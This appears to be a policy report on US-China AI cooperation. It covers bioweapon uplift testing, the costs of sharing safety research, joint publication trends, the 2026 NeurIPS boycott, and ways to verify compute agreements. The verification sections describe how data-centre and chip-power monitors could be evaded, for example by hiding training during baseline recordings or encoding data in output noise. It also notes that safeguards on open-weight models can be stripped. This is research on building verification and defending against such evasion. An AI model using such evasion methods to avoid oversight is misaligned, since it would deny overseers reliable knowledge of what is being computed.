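If the two governments wanted to know whether a model could help a terrorist make a biological weapon, asking it biology questions wouldn't be enough, because a person might find the same answers in a library. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) recommends measuring "harmful capability uplift", the advantage a determined user gains from a model over public documents, search engines and ordinary software. OpenAI and Anthropic have both promised to watch for this kind of help, but few experiments on it have been published.

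A simple version would randomly divide volunteers into two groups and give them harmless tasks that require similar skills. Both groups would have the internet, but only one would have the model. Experts would grade the work without knowing who had used the model. The difference between the groups' scores would be the uplift.

The governments could share only the procedure for this test. It would cover how many volunteers to recruit, how long to give them, how to grade their work and what score should cause alarm. Most of this is ordinary experimental design, and it would help Chinese testers avoid a badly designed test that made a dangerous model look safe. Advice on how to get the best performance from the model is the sensitive part, but the Americans could leave out their newest techniques and still share a useful procedure.

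The questions and reference answers are much more dangerous to share. Even harmless tasks could show which steps American experts think are hardest for a weapon-maker, and a complete set with answers could help train a model to perform those steps. A leaked set would also stop working as a test, since a model might have seen the answers in training. Each country could instead write its own questions to a common standard. Bucknall and colleagues also mention early trials of secure computing environments that let a tester run questions on someone else's model without revealing the questions.

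The risk of sharing results depends on how much detail they include. "This open-weight model gave novices substantial help" is a useful warning, particularly if the developer hasn't released the weights yet. A full list of scores could show where a model's safeguards fail, and scores for an unreleased model would reveal how far ahead its developer is. A pass-or-fail result with a rough level of confidence would give the other government most of what it needs to act.

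So the two sides could share the test procedure and brief results but keep the questions private. Neither side could then be sure that the other's questions were hard enough, which is a real loss, but each government would at least know what a good test looks like.

### When sharing is worth the cost

The leader's choice can take the form of a simple inequality. Sharing makes sense for the leader if

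r × H > p × L

where r is the reduction in the probability of a shared disaster, H is the harm the disaster would do to the leader, p is the probability that the rival learns something useful for building stronger AI, and L is the leader's loss if that happens. Both r and p should include only what results from sharing, not what the rival would have found out anyway.

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose there is a 0.4% chance over five years that terrorists use a Chinese model in an attack that costs the United States $1 trillion. Sharing the test procedure leads to better safeguards, which lower that chance to 0.35%, and sharing the questions as well lowers it to 0.3%. The chance that sharing helps Chinese developers enough to shorten the American lead by a month is 2% if the Americans share only the procedure and 40% if they also share the questions.

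| What the United States shares | Expected harm avoided | Expected cost if a month of lead is worth $5 billion | Expected cost if it is worth $100 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Procedure only | $500 million | $100 million | $2 billion |
| Procedure and questions | $1 billion | $2 billion | $40 billion |

If a month of lead is worth $5 billion, the United States should share the procedure but not the questions. If it is worth $100 billion, the United States should share neither. The threshold above which it should no longer share the procedure is $25 billion.

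The value of the lead is the estimate most likely to change the answer in practice, because people disagree about it so widely. Someone who thinks the first country to build superintelligence will dominate the world may consider even a one-month lead extremely valuable, while Alvin Graylin expects any such advantage to be brief. Two people could therefore agree on how much a joint test would reveal and still disagree about whether to run it. Negotiators have more influence over p, which they can lower by leaving out the questions and the newest testing techniques.

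The value of r is also uncertain and could be negative. According to the RAND commentary, giving a rival better "seatbelts and brakes" may encourage it to drive faster. If Chinese commanders trusted a somewhat safer model enough to put it in charge of weapons, the total danger might rise.

Both outcomes have a Cold War precedent. In the early 1960s the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for permissive action links, which prevent anyone from setting off a nuclear weapon without authority. The early versions were simple enough to explain without revealing how American warheads worked, so p was low and r was high. American officials later hesitated to share the technology with Pakistan, partly because they feared that better control would encourage Pakistan to keep its weapons closer to readiness.

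### What researchers have measured

Nobody appears to have directly measured how much joint safety research strengthens a rival's AI. *Safetywashing* (2024), an early study of a related question, compared dozens of models on safety benchmarks and on tests of general knowledge and reasoning. Models that did well on the general tests also tended to do well on many of the safety benchmarks. This is a good reason to doubt that those benchmarks measure safety separately from general capability. But it is weak evidence that safety research makes models more capable, since more capable models may simply score better on everything.

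More recent figures are assumptions. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, published in summer 2026, supposes that a company has to use 25% of its computing power for safety research. It assumes that this would advance the company's AI as much as using an extra 5% to improve capabilities, so safety work would produce about a fifth as much progress as ordinary development with the same computing power. The project gives no measurement to support this ratio, and it expects most research to combine safety and capabilities work.

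The total may still be small because companies do so little safety research. The economist Li Gan (2026) reports in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* that Anthropic estimated safety took about 6% of its research computing, based on rough labels for a single week. At the AI Futures Project's ratio, that would add about as much to capabilities as 1.2% of the company's research computing. But an average like this can be misleading, because a rival needs to learn only one very useful method, and such a method can come from a small project, as RLHF did.

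There is also some disagreement about which research is safe to share. Work on predicting when larger models will gain new abilities would help governments prepare, but one respondent to *Expert Survey* (2025), on research priorities in AI reliability and security, worried that advances in dual-use AI (AI with both civilian and military uses) could cancel out the safety benefits of this work. This is only one person's opinion, but it suggests that the label "safety" is a poor guide to what a partner might learn.

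### Whether the research reaches China anyway

One objection to this caution is that Chinese developers can already read published safety research. OpenAI and DeepMind published their paper on RLHF in 2017, and DeepMind's *Learning through human feedback* said that such research "needs to be open and collaborative" so that as many developers as possible would adopt good practice. A joint project with China on RLHF would have revealed very little that wasn't in the 2017 paper.

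Knowledge also spreads in other ways, including distillation and staff who change jobs. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models a leading country and a follower six months behind it. At the start, the follower gets 81% of its progress from the leader's knowledge and the rest from its own research. Gan calculated the 81% from several assumptions, including that the follower would need a year to catch up if the leader stopped, and did not measure it. If the true share is close to that, a few joint safety projects would add little to what China already learns. But the model also implies that slowing the spread of knowledge would protect the lead for longer, so people who want to guard American research can cite the same figure.

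The RAND commentary accepts that Chinese researchers will probably discover most of the same things in time, but argues that a lead of even a few months could matter, especially if AI progress speeds up. The history of RLHF gives this argument some support. More than five years passed between the 2017 paper and ChatGPT, and according to Christiano's critic, Anthropic was the only other company focused on capabilities that had set up its own RLHF system by then. A published method may be of limited use to developers who don't yet see its value or know how to make it work on a large model, and experienced partners could teach them both.

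The objection is therefore strong for finished methods in published papers and weak for practical know-how. It also weakens both the case against cooperation and the case for it. If China will soon have a safety technique anyway, sharing it does little to hurt the United States but also prevents little harm, so both r and p in the inequality get smaller. The best candidates for sharing are safety techniques that Chinese developers would otherwise be slow to adopt and that contain little else of value.

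Some safety advocates go further and would publish nearly everything. The AI Futures Project suggests that companies should have to publish the code and results of their required safety research, with limited exceptions. A company that secretly used that research time to improve its models would be funding work that its competitors got free. Planned Obsolescence's *Total research transparency would be nice* makes a similar case for openness as part of the US-China deal that Daniel Kokotajlo proposes. Openness would help each side see what the other was doing under such a deal, but without one it would mostly help whichever side was behind, which in 2026 is China.

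### What evidence would settle the question

Better evidence on whether safety research also advances capabilities would be very valuable. In his paper on computing power, Gan models a regulator who must decide how much of it a company should spend on safety before knowing how safety research works. In one of his main cases, not knowing whether safety work also advances capabilities raises the probability of catastrophe by up to 5.9 percentage points compared with the best choice the regulator could make if it knew. Finding out would remove that added risk, whereas finding out whether safety research is unproductive would not reduce it at all. The model covers a single company in an assumed scenario, so it can't show how large spillover is, but it does suggest that researchers should try to measure spillover before they argue much further about the ratings.

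Developers could start by giving two copies of the same model the same amount of further training, using a new safety technique on only one. They could then run private tests of coding, science and reasoning to see whether that copy had become more capable than the other. For a testing method, they could check whether engineers who had seen it built a better model than engineers who hadn't. Repeating these experiments for verification, protocols, infrastructure and evaluations would produce numerical estimates to use instead of words like "moderate".

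Those experiments would not show how much China gains from working with Americans. To measure that, researchers could study the technical papers that Chinese developers publish, recording which American safety methods appear in them and how long each method took to appear. If Chinese companies adopt published methods within weeks and get the same results, there is little left to protect. If they take years, or succeed only after hiring someone who has used the method before, direct contact matters a great deal.

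A small joint project would provide the most direct evidence. The two governments could start with the procedure for the biological test and let independent auditors estimate what each side had learned. The AI Futures Project proposes something similar within American companies, where auditors would estimate how much a company's best models could gain from its safety research. In a joint project, the auditors would also need access to the Chinese laboratory, which Beijing might refuse. If they found that the work had saved Chinese developers only a few days, the governments would have a strong argument for sharing test procedures more widely. If it had saved them a month or more, through knowledge they could not have found in published papers, there would be good reason to share only written protocols.

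## How much research the two countries share, and who gains

American and Chinese scientists already publish AI research together, so researchers can measure how much the two countries share and what happens to scientists who lose a partner in the other country. Joint papers are a small part of AI research. Studies differ on whether these papers are becoming rarer, largely because the studies use different counting methods.

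### How many AI papers are joint

NeurIPS (Neural Information Processing Systems) is the leading annual AI research conference. For WIRED's *The US and China Are Collaborating More Closely on AI*, the reporter Will Knight used an AI coding tool to search NeurIPS papers' author lists for American and Chinese institutions. He found 141 joint papers out of 5,290 in 2025, and 134 out of 4,497 the year before. The number rose by 5%, but the share fell from 3.0% to 2.7%, too small a change over one year to mean much. The totals include papers from Europe and elsewhere, so the share of American or Chinese papers with a co-author in the other country must be higher.

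Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) found a gloomier trend over a longer period. They analysed 1.4 million AI publications from 2000 to 2025 and divided the period into four phases. The West dominated until 2009, China rose until 2016, collaboration peaked between 2017 and 2021, and the network has been splitting since 2022, which they call "strategic bifurcation". Marina Zhang told The Wire China that the US-Chinese partnership in AI was strongest in 2019.

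In 2025 the Australian Strategic Policy Institute (ASPI), a think tank, published figures for 74 technologies it considers critical, based on more than 7 million papers. ASPI's *US and Chinese tech research is decoupling* also puts the peak in joint research in 2019. Nearly half of China's international collaborations involved American scientists in 2016, but just over a quarter did in the latest data. The United States is still China's largest partner, and part of the drop in its share comes from China's growing work with other countries, such as Pakistan and Saudi Arabia.

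The evidence on AI safety research is older. Bucknall and colleagues report that China overtook Britain in 2017 as the main foreign source of co-authors for American safety researchers, and has stayed ahead since. They left out 2023 and 2024 because the data were incomplete, so their figures miss most of the boom in safety research that followed ChatGPT. They also found most American safety papers had no foreign co-author.

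### Why the counts disagree

Suppose the United States and China each publish 100 papers in a year, including 10 they wrote together. Some years later the United States still publishes 100, China publishes 400, and 12 are joint. The number of joint papers has risen by 20%. Their share of American papers has risen from 10% to 12%, but their share of Chinese papers has fallen from 10% to 3%. ASPI calculates what it calls collaboration intensity by dividing the number of joint papers by the geometric mean of the two countries' output (the square root of the product of the two totals). In this example, collaboration intensity has fallen from 10% to 6%.

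All these figures are correct, but they measure different things. The number of joint papers better shows how much direct contact the two countries have, while intensity better shows whether their research communities are drifting apart. Something like the example has happened. China's output of articles in all fields almost doubled between 2018 and 2023, according to Scientific American's *China-U.S. Science Collaborations Are Declining, Slowing Key Research*, and the share with American co-authors fell. ASPI finds that US-Chinese collaboration intensity is returning to its 2005 level.

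Arithmetic doesn't fully explain the decline, because ASPI's measure of the volume of joint work has also fallen since 2019. The trend also depends on the field. Japanese government analysts found that the number of joint US-Chinese papers across all fields fell by 5% in 2021. Joint AI papers rose by about 3% that year, according to the Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), which tracks research data. Joint work in AI seems to have held up better than in other sciences, at least for a while.

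The data sources also differ. ASPI and Zhang and colleagues both use Web of Science, which covers journals best, but AI researchers publish much of their best work at conferences. WIRED looked at a single conference, where the authors are unusually international and successful, so its count could hold steady even if there were a decline elsewhere.

In *Polarization and Integration in Global AI Research*, Gallo, Di Clemente and Lengyel (2026) tried to account for scale. Using about 2 million AI papers, they calculated how many joint papers each pair of countries would have if collaborations formed at random, given how much each country collaborates overall. The number of joint US-Chinese papers grew between 2000 and 2021 but fell further and further below this expected level. Citations between the two countries followed the same pattern.

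This divergence began long before the 2018 investigations of scientists with links to China. Most of the largest producers of AI research, including the big European countries, have also diverged from one another. Political tension therefore can't fully explain the US-Chinese gap, though it may well have widened it.

### Whether joint papers are better

The main study of who benefits from joint AI papers is *China and the U.S. produce more impactful AI research when collaborating together* (2024), by AlShebli, Memon and colleagues. They used a database of 5.4 million AI papers published between 2000 and 2021 and assigned each paper to the country of its last author, who usually heads the laboratory. They counted a paper as joint if it had a co-author in the other country.

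AlShebli and colleagues matched each joint paper with papers from the same year that had the same team size and last-author institution but no partner in the other country. They then compared the citations the papers received in their first two years. Without matching, the comparison would be misleading, because joint papers have larger teams and the Chinese-led ones come more often from top institutions.

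Chinese-led papers with American co-authors had more citations than matched papers without them throughout the period. American-led papers with a Chinese co-author had no citation advantage in the first decade but had significantly more citations than their matches in the last five years. American researchers thus appear to have gained little from the partnership until Chinese research improved.

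The citation advantage can't prove that collaboration itself made the papers better. AlShebli and colleagues compared papers with the same last author and the advantage remained, so it can't be explained just by better laboratory heads collaborating more. But a laboratory head might still keep the most promising project, or the strongest student, for an international partnership.

A joint paper may also reach more readers, since its authors can promote it to colleagues in two countries. To test for this, AlShebli and colleagues left out citations from the lead author's own country and still found an advantage. But they kept citations from the partner's country, so an American-led paper could gain extra readers in China through its Chinese co-author without being any better.

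Their evidence from conferences is more convincing on this point. Joint papers were more likely than others to appear at the five top AI conferences, where reviewers can't see the authors' names, so fame and contacts should matter much less. Joint teams could still have done better by choosing better projects.

AlShebli and colleagues also compared partner countries and found that American-led papers did best with Chinese co-authors, while Chinese-led papers did better with partners in India, South Korea, Australia, Britain and Canada than with Americans. They suggest that the United States may have more to lose from policies that discourage joint work, but say this needs more research. Their data end in 2021, before language models became the focus of much of the field.

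### What scientists lost when joint work became risky

Cause and effect are easier to judge when an event breaks up partnerships for reasons unrelated to the quality of the research. Two American programs of investigation that began in 2018 are fairly close to such an event. The Justice Department launched its China Initiative, and the National Institutes of Health (NIH) started asking universities about scientists who had not disclosed foreign funding. By July 2021 the NIH cases had involved at least 214 scientists, about 90% of them over links to China, but many more scientists had reason to worry.

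Economists and political scientists have compared researchers who have ties to the other country with similar researchers who don't, before and after the change. If both groups had been on the same path, a gap that opens afterwards is probably due to the political pressure. Jia, Roberts and colleagues (2024) studied American life scientists this way in *The impact of US–China tensions on US science*, and Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) studied American scientists across many fields in *Pivoting as an Adaptive Strategy to Geopolitical Tensions in U.S. Science*. Aghion, Antonin and colleagues (2025) examined researchers in China in *Scientific Isolation?*. Flynn, Glennon and colleagues (2024) looked at both countries in *Building a Wall Around Science*, but used 2016 as the starting point because hostile rhetoric rose during that year's American election.

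| Study | Scientists affected | Comparison group | What changed for those affected, relative to the comparison group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jia and colleagues | 35,140 US life scientists who had written with colleagues in China | 78,086 whose foreign co-authors were in other countries | About 2% fewer papers and 10% fewer citations |
| Li and colleagues | 6,926 US scientists with at least three papers with Chinese co-authors | 13,685 similar scientists whose foreign co-authors were elsewhere | 17.5% less federal funding a year; more changes of research topic |
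| Aghion and colleagues | 23,662 researchers in China who relied on American co-authors | 17,858 who relied on European co-authors | 6% fewer citations and 9% fewer papers in top journals |
| Flynn and colleagues | Ethnically Chinese scientists in the United States | Other US scientists with similar records | 8–11% lower productivity; 10% more likely to stop publishing |

Scientists in both countries lost similar amounts per person. Aghion and colleagues counted 146,000 researchers in China with American co-authors in 2018 and 99,000 in the United States with Chinese ones, so the total loss was probably larger in China. They roughly estimate that Chinese researchers would have published about 72,000 papers in top journals in 2021, instead of 60,000, if the partnerships had not been lost. By their account, China's output kept rising despite the loss. The effect on its total number of papers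 was only about 4%.

The results from China also bear on whether researchers learn more from direct contact than from reading. Chinese researchers who lost American co-authors soon found others elsewhere, but with weaker publication records. Their loss in top-journal papers was about four times what would be expected if each American had contributed only an equal share of a joint paper. By contrast, Flynn and colleagues found little or no fall in output among researchers in China who had mostly cited American work. Losing a co-author apparently reduced researchers' output more than the worsening political climate did for those who mainly read American papers.

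That comparison gives some support to the fear that joint projects pass on know-how that published papers don't contain. But an American co-author may also bring money, equipment or a better chance with a leading journal. Flynn and colleagues' data also end in 2019, which may be too early to show a decline in China.

The United States also lost students. Flynn and colleagues found that ethnically Chinese students became 15% less likely to start an American doctorate after 2016. They estimate that at least 5,760 fewer Chinese science students came between 2016 and 2019 than otherwise would have. Most of those students seem to have gone to other English-speaking countries rather than stayed in China.

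Fewer students now probably means fewer joint papers later, because people who have lived in both countries do much of the joint work. AlShebli and colleagues found that AI scientists who had moved from China to the United States wrote 42% of their papers with co-authors in China, compared with about 1.5% for similar scientists who had not. For those who had moved the other way, the figures were 54% and 3%.

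It is unclear how far these results apply to AI. Jia and colleagues studied only life sciences, where NIH money matters most, and the other studies combine many fields. Some evidence suggests that computer scientists suffered too. Li and colleagues found that the scientists who stopped publishing were concentrated in fields that include engineering and computing. *Caught in the Crossfire*, a survey of Chinese-origin scientists in the United States, found that engineering and computer science faculty were especially likely to consider avoiding federal grants.

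The pandemic can't explain the whole decline in joint work. Joint US-Chinese papers in all fields began to fall in 2019, and fell more than China's joint papers with Europe, according to *Changes in co-publication patterns* (2022).

In AI, the balance of gains from joint research has probably shifted towards the United States. Aghion and colleagues found that Chinese researchers lost most in fields that Americans dominated, and Americans no longer dominate AI research as they did in 2018. Tsinghua University was the most common author affiliation at NeurIPS in 2025, with Google second, according to KrASIA. A Chinese AI researcher who loses an American partner now has many more good alternatives at home.

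### Microsoft's Chinese laboratory and shared models

Some of the most important joint work happened inside Microsoft. Bill Gates set up Microsoft Research Asia in China in 1998, with Kai-Fu Lee as its first head. In 2015 a team there led by Kaiming He introduced residual networks, which solved a problem that had held back the field.

A neural network passes information through many layers, each of which transforms it. Deeper networks should be more capable, but before this work, networks beyond a certain depth were harder to train and performed worse. Kaiming He's team added shortcuts that take the input to a block of layers and add it directly to the block's output. If the input is x and the layers compute F(x), the block passes on x + F(x). The layers then only have to learn a correction to x, which can be close to zero where no correction would help. This made it practical to train networks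 with more than 100 layers. Transformers, the design behind today's language models, use the same kind of shortcut.

It is hard to divide the gains from that discovery between the two countries. Microsoft got the work of excellent Chinese researchers, and the team published the method, so any AI developer could use it. China also gained experienced people. Lee later founded 01.AI, a Chinese AI company, and Bucknall and colleagues say that American ventures of this kind significantly boosted the Chinese technology industry.

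Researchers in the two countries now use each other's AI models more often than they work together. In WIRED's analysis of NeurIPS 2025, 106 papers with authors at Chinese institutions made important use of Llama, the open-weight models from the American company Meta, and 63 papers with authors at American institutions used Alibaba's Qwen models. Chinese models have also spread well beyond research. *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), a paper for a US congressional commission, reports that by March 2026 developers had made more than 100,000 modified versions of Qwen, more than of any other model family on the Hugging Face platform.

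This exchange requires no contact between the scientists. An American who wants to study why a model deceives its users can download Qwen and examine its weights without asking anyone at Alibaba. Jeffrey Ding told WIRED that the two countries' AI ecosystems are "inextricably enmeshed" and that both benefit. But the benefit depends on companies continuing to release their weights.

### The NeurIPS dispute of 2026

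In March 2026 a dispute arose over NeurIPS, the main conference for AI researchers. On 23 March the California foundation that runs it published a handbook saying that year's conference would not accept papers from institutions under US sanctions. The handbook linked to a government database that covered far more organizations than the law required the foundation to exclude. The Standard's *China boycotts top AI conference after ban on papers* reported that the database included Huawei and the chipmaker SMIC. It also included AI companies such as SenseTime and Megvii.

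Senior researchers in China quickly resigned from conference roles, and the China Computer Federation urged its members to stay away unless the rule changed, according to Caixin Global (2026). On 27 March the China Association for Science and Technology, the country's largest scientific federation, announced a boycott. NeurIPS apologized and withdrew the rule the same day. The conference had meant to exclude only people and groups on a narrower list aimed at terrorists and drug traffickers, and it blamed a misunderstanding with its lawyers, as The Transmitter also reported.

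The apology did not end the boycott. The association stopped funding trips to the conference and said it would not count papers accepted there in 2026 as achievements when it assessed scientists. A Chinese researcher who had helped run earlier conferences told The Wire China that many colleagues would not submit papers because they feared it would look "politically incorrect" and hurt their careers. Chinese scientific bodies also asked the organizers of domestic conferences how those conferences could compete better with foreign ones.

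Nobody in the US government had ordered the ban, so the dispute is an example of institutions going further than the law requires. The dispute also gave Chinese officials a reason to build up their own conferences. Paul Triolo called it a potential "watershed moment" in Briefly's *AI Research Is Getting Harder to Separate From Geopolitics*, and argued that attracting Chinese researchers to NeurIPS serves American interests. Americans who attend can learn what Chinese laboratories are working on, and many joint projects start with conversations at such meetings.

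The 2026 conference takes place in Sydney in December. If Knight repeats his count and finds far fewer than 141 joint papers, the boycott will be one likely reason. Fewer Chinese submissions would lower the count even if scientists were collaborating as much as before.

### Knowledge that passes without a joint paper

All these studies identify countries by the institutions that authors list. A paper by a Chinese student at Stanford and an American professor counts as American, although the student may take the knowledge home. A professor with posts in both countries can write a "joint" paper alone. The number of researchers listing both American and Chinese affiliations fell by more than 20% between 2019 and 2021, according to an analysis that Scientific American cites. Some of the apparent decline in joint research may therefore come from people who dropped a second affiliation after investigators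 made it risky, but continued the same work.

Researchers in each country learn much by reading the other's published work. Min, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Has China caught up to the US in AI research?*, measured how long Chinese researchers took to move into the topics Americans were studying, and found that the delay had disappeared by 2018. They attribute this partly to open papers and algorithms and partly to Chinese scientists who had worked abroad, neither of which requires the two countries to write papers together.

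Co-authorship data also leave out what companies keep secret, so the know-how that matters most to the AI race hardly appears in any database. Citations do not measure military or commercial value either. None of the studies tested whether joint work had helped anyone build a stronger or safer model.

In 2025 Congress was considering sweeping bans on joint research, according to Kan and Meghjani's *US-China tension fuels decoupling in tech research, study shows*. A ban could end most of the collaborations that WIRED counted at NeurIPS. Developers in each country could still read the other's papers and download its open-weight models, but fewer scientists would know anyone in the other country well enough to ask how a method really works.

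## Can promises be checked, and do talks change conduct?

People who disagree about joint research often also disagree about the more basic question of whether a rival government's promise is worth having. If neither side can find out whether the other is keeping its word, a promise to hold back favours whichever side cheats. Outsiders can't yet check most of the AI promises that Washington and Beijing have made since 2023.

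### What each promise would need

The pledge to keep humans involved in military decisions is probably the hardest to check. A drone that waits for an officer's approval can look exactly like one that doesn't, and a software update could turn one into the other. Inspectors would have to examine the software in the other country's weapons, which neither military is likely to allow. As TechRadar notes, neither government has said how anyone would monitor compliance.

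*Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) rates how well states could verify several kinds of AI agreement. It makes pessimistic assumptions, for example that developers could spread training across many small data centres.

| Type of agreement | Verifiable today? | After five years of serious effort? |
|---|---|---|
| Share knowledge of AI risks | Yes, if the sender accepts the risk of misuse | The same |
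| Pool resources for a common goal | Yes | Yes |
| Detect and respond to computing emergencies | No | Maybe |
| Regulate what data centres compute | No | Yes |
| Regulate AI-enabled weapons | Very limited | Limited |

Pooling resources is relatively easy to verify because members of a joint institution can usually see what it is doing. This favours joint projects, although neither partner could use a shared laboratory to see what the other was doing at home.

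Most research on verification concerns data centres, particularly limits on large training runs. Ideally governments would ban dangerous AI itself, but nobody understands the dangers well enough to write that rule, so *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) uses the size of a training run as a stand-in for danger. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), want a coalition led by the United States and China to limit the size of training runs.

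*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) focuses on projects that use thousands of AI chips for months. An inspector would need to know whether the operator's declared work followed the rules, whether its known data centres also did undeclared work, and whether it had other data centres that it hadn't declared. Different methods help answer each question.

### Recording what enters and leaves a data centre

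Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, propose putting a recording device on every cable between a data centre and the outside world. It would work like this:

1. The device turns each piece of passing data into a hash, a short code that would change if anyone altered the data. The inspector receives only the hashes.
2. The operator stores the original data.
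3. Later, the inspector picks some hashes at random and asks for the data behind them.
4. The operator sends that data to a secure facility, which confirms that it matches the hashes and repeats the computation to see whether the declared model really produces those answers.
5. The inspector learns whether the data passed, but doesn't see the data.

The inspector needs few samples, however much traffic the data centre handles. If the operator has misreported one record in 1,000, an inspector who checks 3,200 records at random has about a 96% chance of finding at least one false record, because the chance of missing them all is 0.999 to the power of 3,200, or about 4%.

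Both sides also have to trust the device. An optical splitter would let the operator see everything the inspector receives, so the device couldn't secretly copy a model. The device would overwrite spare fields in the data packets and even out the packets' timing to stop the operator from hiding messages in them.

This method would make it hard to send the results of secret work out by cable, but wouldn't prevent the work. Somebody could still carry a finished model out on a disk unless guards watched the building. Repeating a computation exactly is also difficult because AI chips don't always give the same output twice, and an operator could hide information in the small differences.

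Cankaya and colleagues have published a design, and they expect a demonstration device to cost about as much as a few months' work by a small team of engineers. Related pilots were under way by mid-2026, according to *AI Verification is needed for the US & China*, by the engineering firm Amodo. Amodo is building one on a single rack of Nvidia H200 chips. Lucid Computing, a startup, has a test site where a government-funded team attacks verification systems and publishes the results, including the failures. These trials are very small compared with a frontier data centre, which can have 100,000 chips or more.

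### Measuring a chip's electric current

An inspector could also watch how much electricity the chips use. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) clamped a sensor to the power supply of one H200 chip and recorded 23.4 hours of current. A program trained on recordings of permitted activity (answering users' requests or sitting idle) then raised an alarm whenever the current looked different from those recordings for several seconds.

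The program flagged at least 99.9% of the five-second periods that contained forbidden training, even when Kimpson disguised the training in five different ways. In continuous monitoring, it caught all 188 episodes of training hidden between spells of permitted work, typically within three seconds. It gave one false alarm in 8.8 hours, a rate that would produce more than 11,000 false alarms an hour across 100,000 chips. But one alarm is too few to estimate the rate reliably, and inspectors could combine readings from many chips.

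The more serious weakness is that an operator could secretly train a model while the inspector records permitted activity. Kimpson added 90 seconds of training to the 28 minutes of recordings used to set the alarm threshold. The monitor then missed all the training in one of his disguised runs and still raised no alarm on permitted work. It still caught undisguised training, so testing it that way didn't reveal the problem. Kimpson used a tiny model and did not test an operator who adjusted the disguise to fool the monitor.

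Electricity use is a poor guide to how much computing a machine has done. In *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) calculated that in the worst case, an inspector using a power meter can't rule out hidden work greater than the machine's entire capacity for its declared type of work. With the strictest additional checks, which include letting the inspector repeat the declared work, the figure fell to about 6%.

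### Testing a secret model with secret questions

Some AI chips can already use encryption to hide data from their owner while processing it, and can certify which program they ran. The industry calls this confidential computing. Suppose American officials have a test for biological weapons knowledge and a Chinese company has an unreleased model. Both sides would inspect the testing software and then run it on such a chip. The Americans would see the score but not the model, and the Chinese would not see the questions.

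This would largely solve the problem of using dangerous test questions without sharing them. Harack (2026), in *AI Verification*, reports that the non-profit OpenMined, the UK's AI Security Institute and Anthropic have demonstrated such an exchange, in which each party had data it wanted to keep private. He thinks the approach is ready for commercial models.

The chips' security features aren't ready to protect state secrets, because chip companies did not design them to withstand attacks by the United States or China. Baker and colleagues cite Intel's count of 55 weaknesses that researchers found in 2024 in Intel's and AMD's versions of these and related features. Chinese inspectors would also have to trust American chips, or American inspectors would have to trust Chinese ones. Fixing a hardware flaw could mean replacing the chips, which would cost about $120 billion for 4 million Nvidia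 H100s. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) finds that the gap between today's chips and ones that could resist a determined state is narrowing but still substantial.

Harack and colleagues propose adding a neutral data centre that both countries build and guard together. It could run the sensitive tests for this method and repeat the computations for the network recorders.

### Data centres nobody has declared

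These methods work only if the inspector knows where the chips are. To find hidden data centres, Baker and colleagues suggest tracking random samples of chips from the factory until their owners destroy them. Tracking chips that China imports would be easier than tracking those it makes, which would require Beijing to open its factories. Governments can also use satellite images, spies, interviews with staff and whistleblowers. These require little new technology, but their success depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal they are.

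In July 2025, Harack and colleagues thought that a serious effort could make rules for data centres verifiable within a few years. They thought recording devices outside the chips might take only months to develop, while new chip features would take several years to spread. The 2026 experiments support their view that the problem is solvable, but the work to date is much smaller than the effort they had in mind.

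Chinese and Western scholars have started working on verification together. In *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (24 November 2026), Shih, Song and colleagues discuss how to turn broad goals for AI into claims each side can check. They acknowledge that some methods are more mature than others and that finding arrangements both countries accept will take more research and testing.

### Two Cold War precedents

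Supporters of cooperation often point out that the United States and the Soviet Union worked together on nuclear safety. In the early 1960s the Americans could share basic designs for nuclear weapon locks without revealing warhead secrets, and Bucknall and colleagues note that both sides saw a clear benefit in preventing accidental escalation.

Better Soviet locks made the United States safer whatever Moscow's intentions were, so the Americans didn't need a Soviet promise in return, or inspectors to check one. The case is good evidence for giving a rival certain kinds of help, but not for trusting its promises. Sharing a software fix for a hospital network is similar, because it helps the giver even if the other side does nothing in return.

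The comparison with weapon locks fails for many other AI safeguards. A lock stays on a bomb that the military controls, but anyone who downloads an open-weight model can alter it and may be able to remove its safeguards. Some safety methods have also made AI models more useful, whereas a lock doesn't make a bomb more powerful.

The Joint Verification Experiment of 1988 is a closer precedent for checking promises. In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union signed a treaty limiting underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons, but they argued for years about how to measure the explosions. In August 1988 Soviet scientists measured an American test in Nevada, and in September American scientists measured a Soviet test in Kazakhstan. Bucknall and colleagues credit the experiment with helping to advance arms control, and the treaty came into force in 1990.

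Each side gave the other access to a test site and learned how the other's measuring equipment worked. Neither had to reveal how its warheads worked, because compliance with the treaty depended only on the force of the explosion. The governments had already agreed on the limit, so the scientists had a clear practical problem to solve.

A limit on AI training would be harder to check than a limit on nuclear tests. Seismometers in other countries can detect a large underground explosion, but a training run makes no such signal. A kiloton is also a fixed measure, whereas better algorithms let developers build more capable models with the same amount of computing, so negotiators would have to keep revising the limit. Nuclear tests also didn't have to be told apart from ordinary commercial use. Cankaya and colleagues note that computing power has far more mixed uses than the materials for a nuclear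 bomb, so inspectors would have to find forbidden work among millions of harmless requests.

A small AI version of the 1988 experiment would still be worth trying. Each country could let the other's engineers attach sensors to a few racks of older chips, then try to hide a training run from them. The teams would have few secrets to protect if they used a public model. Verification research is also among the areas least likely to strengthen a rival's AI. The engineers would learn how the sensors fail before either government had to rely on them. There is some historical support for doing this technical work early. Harack and colleagues write that new ways to verify missiles late in the Cold War widened the range of possible deals and eventually helped make the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles possible.

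### Whether each government acts on the risks it names

Without inspections, the best evidence of a government's sincerity may be what it requires of its own companies. Its warnings to other countries about runaway AI are less believable if it requires nothing at home.

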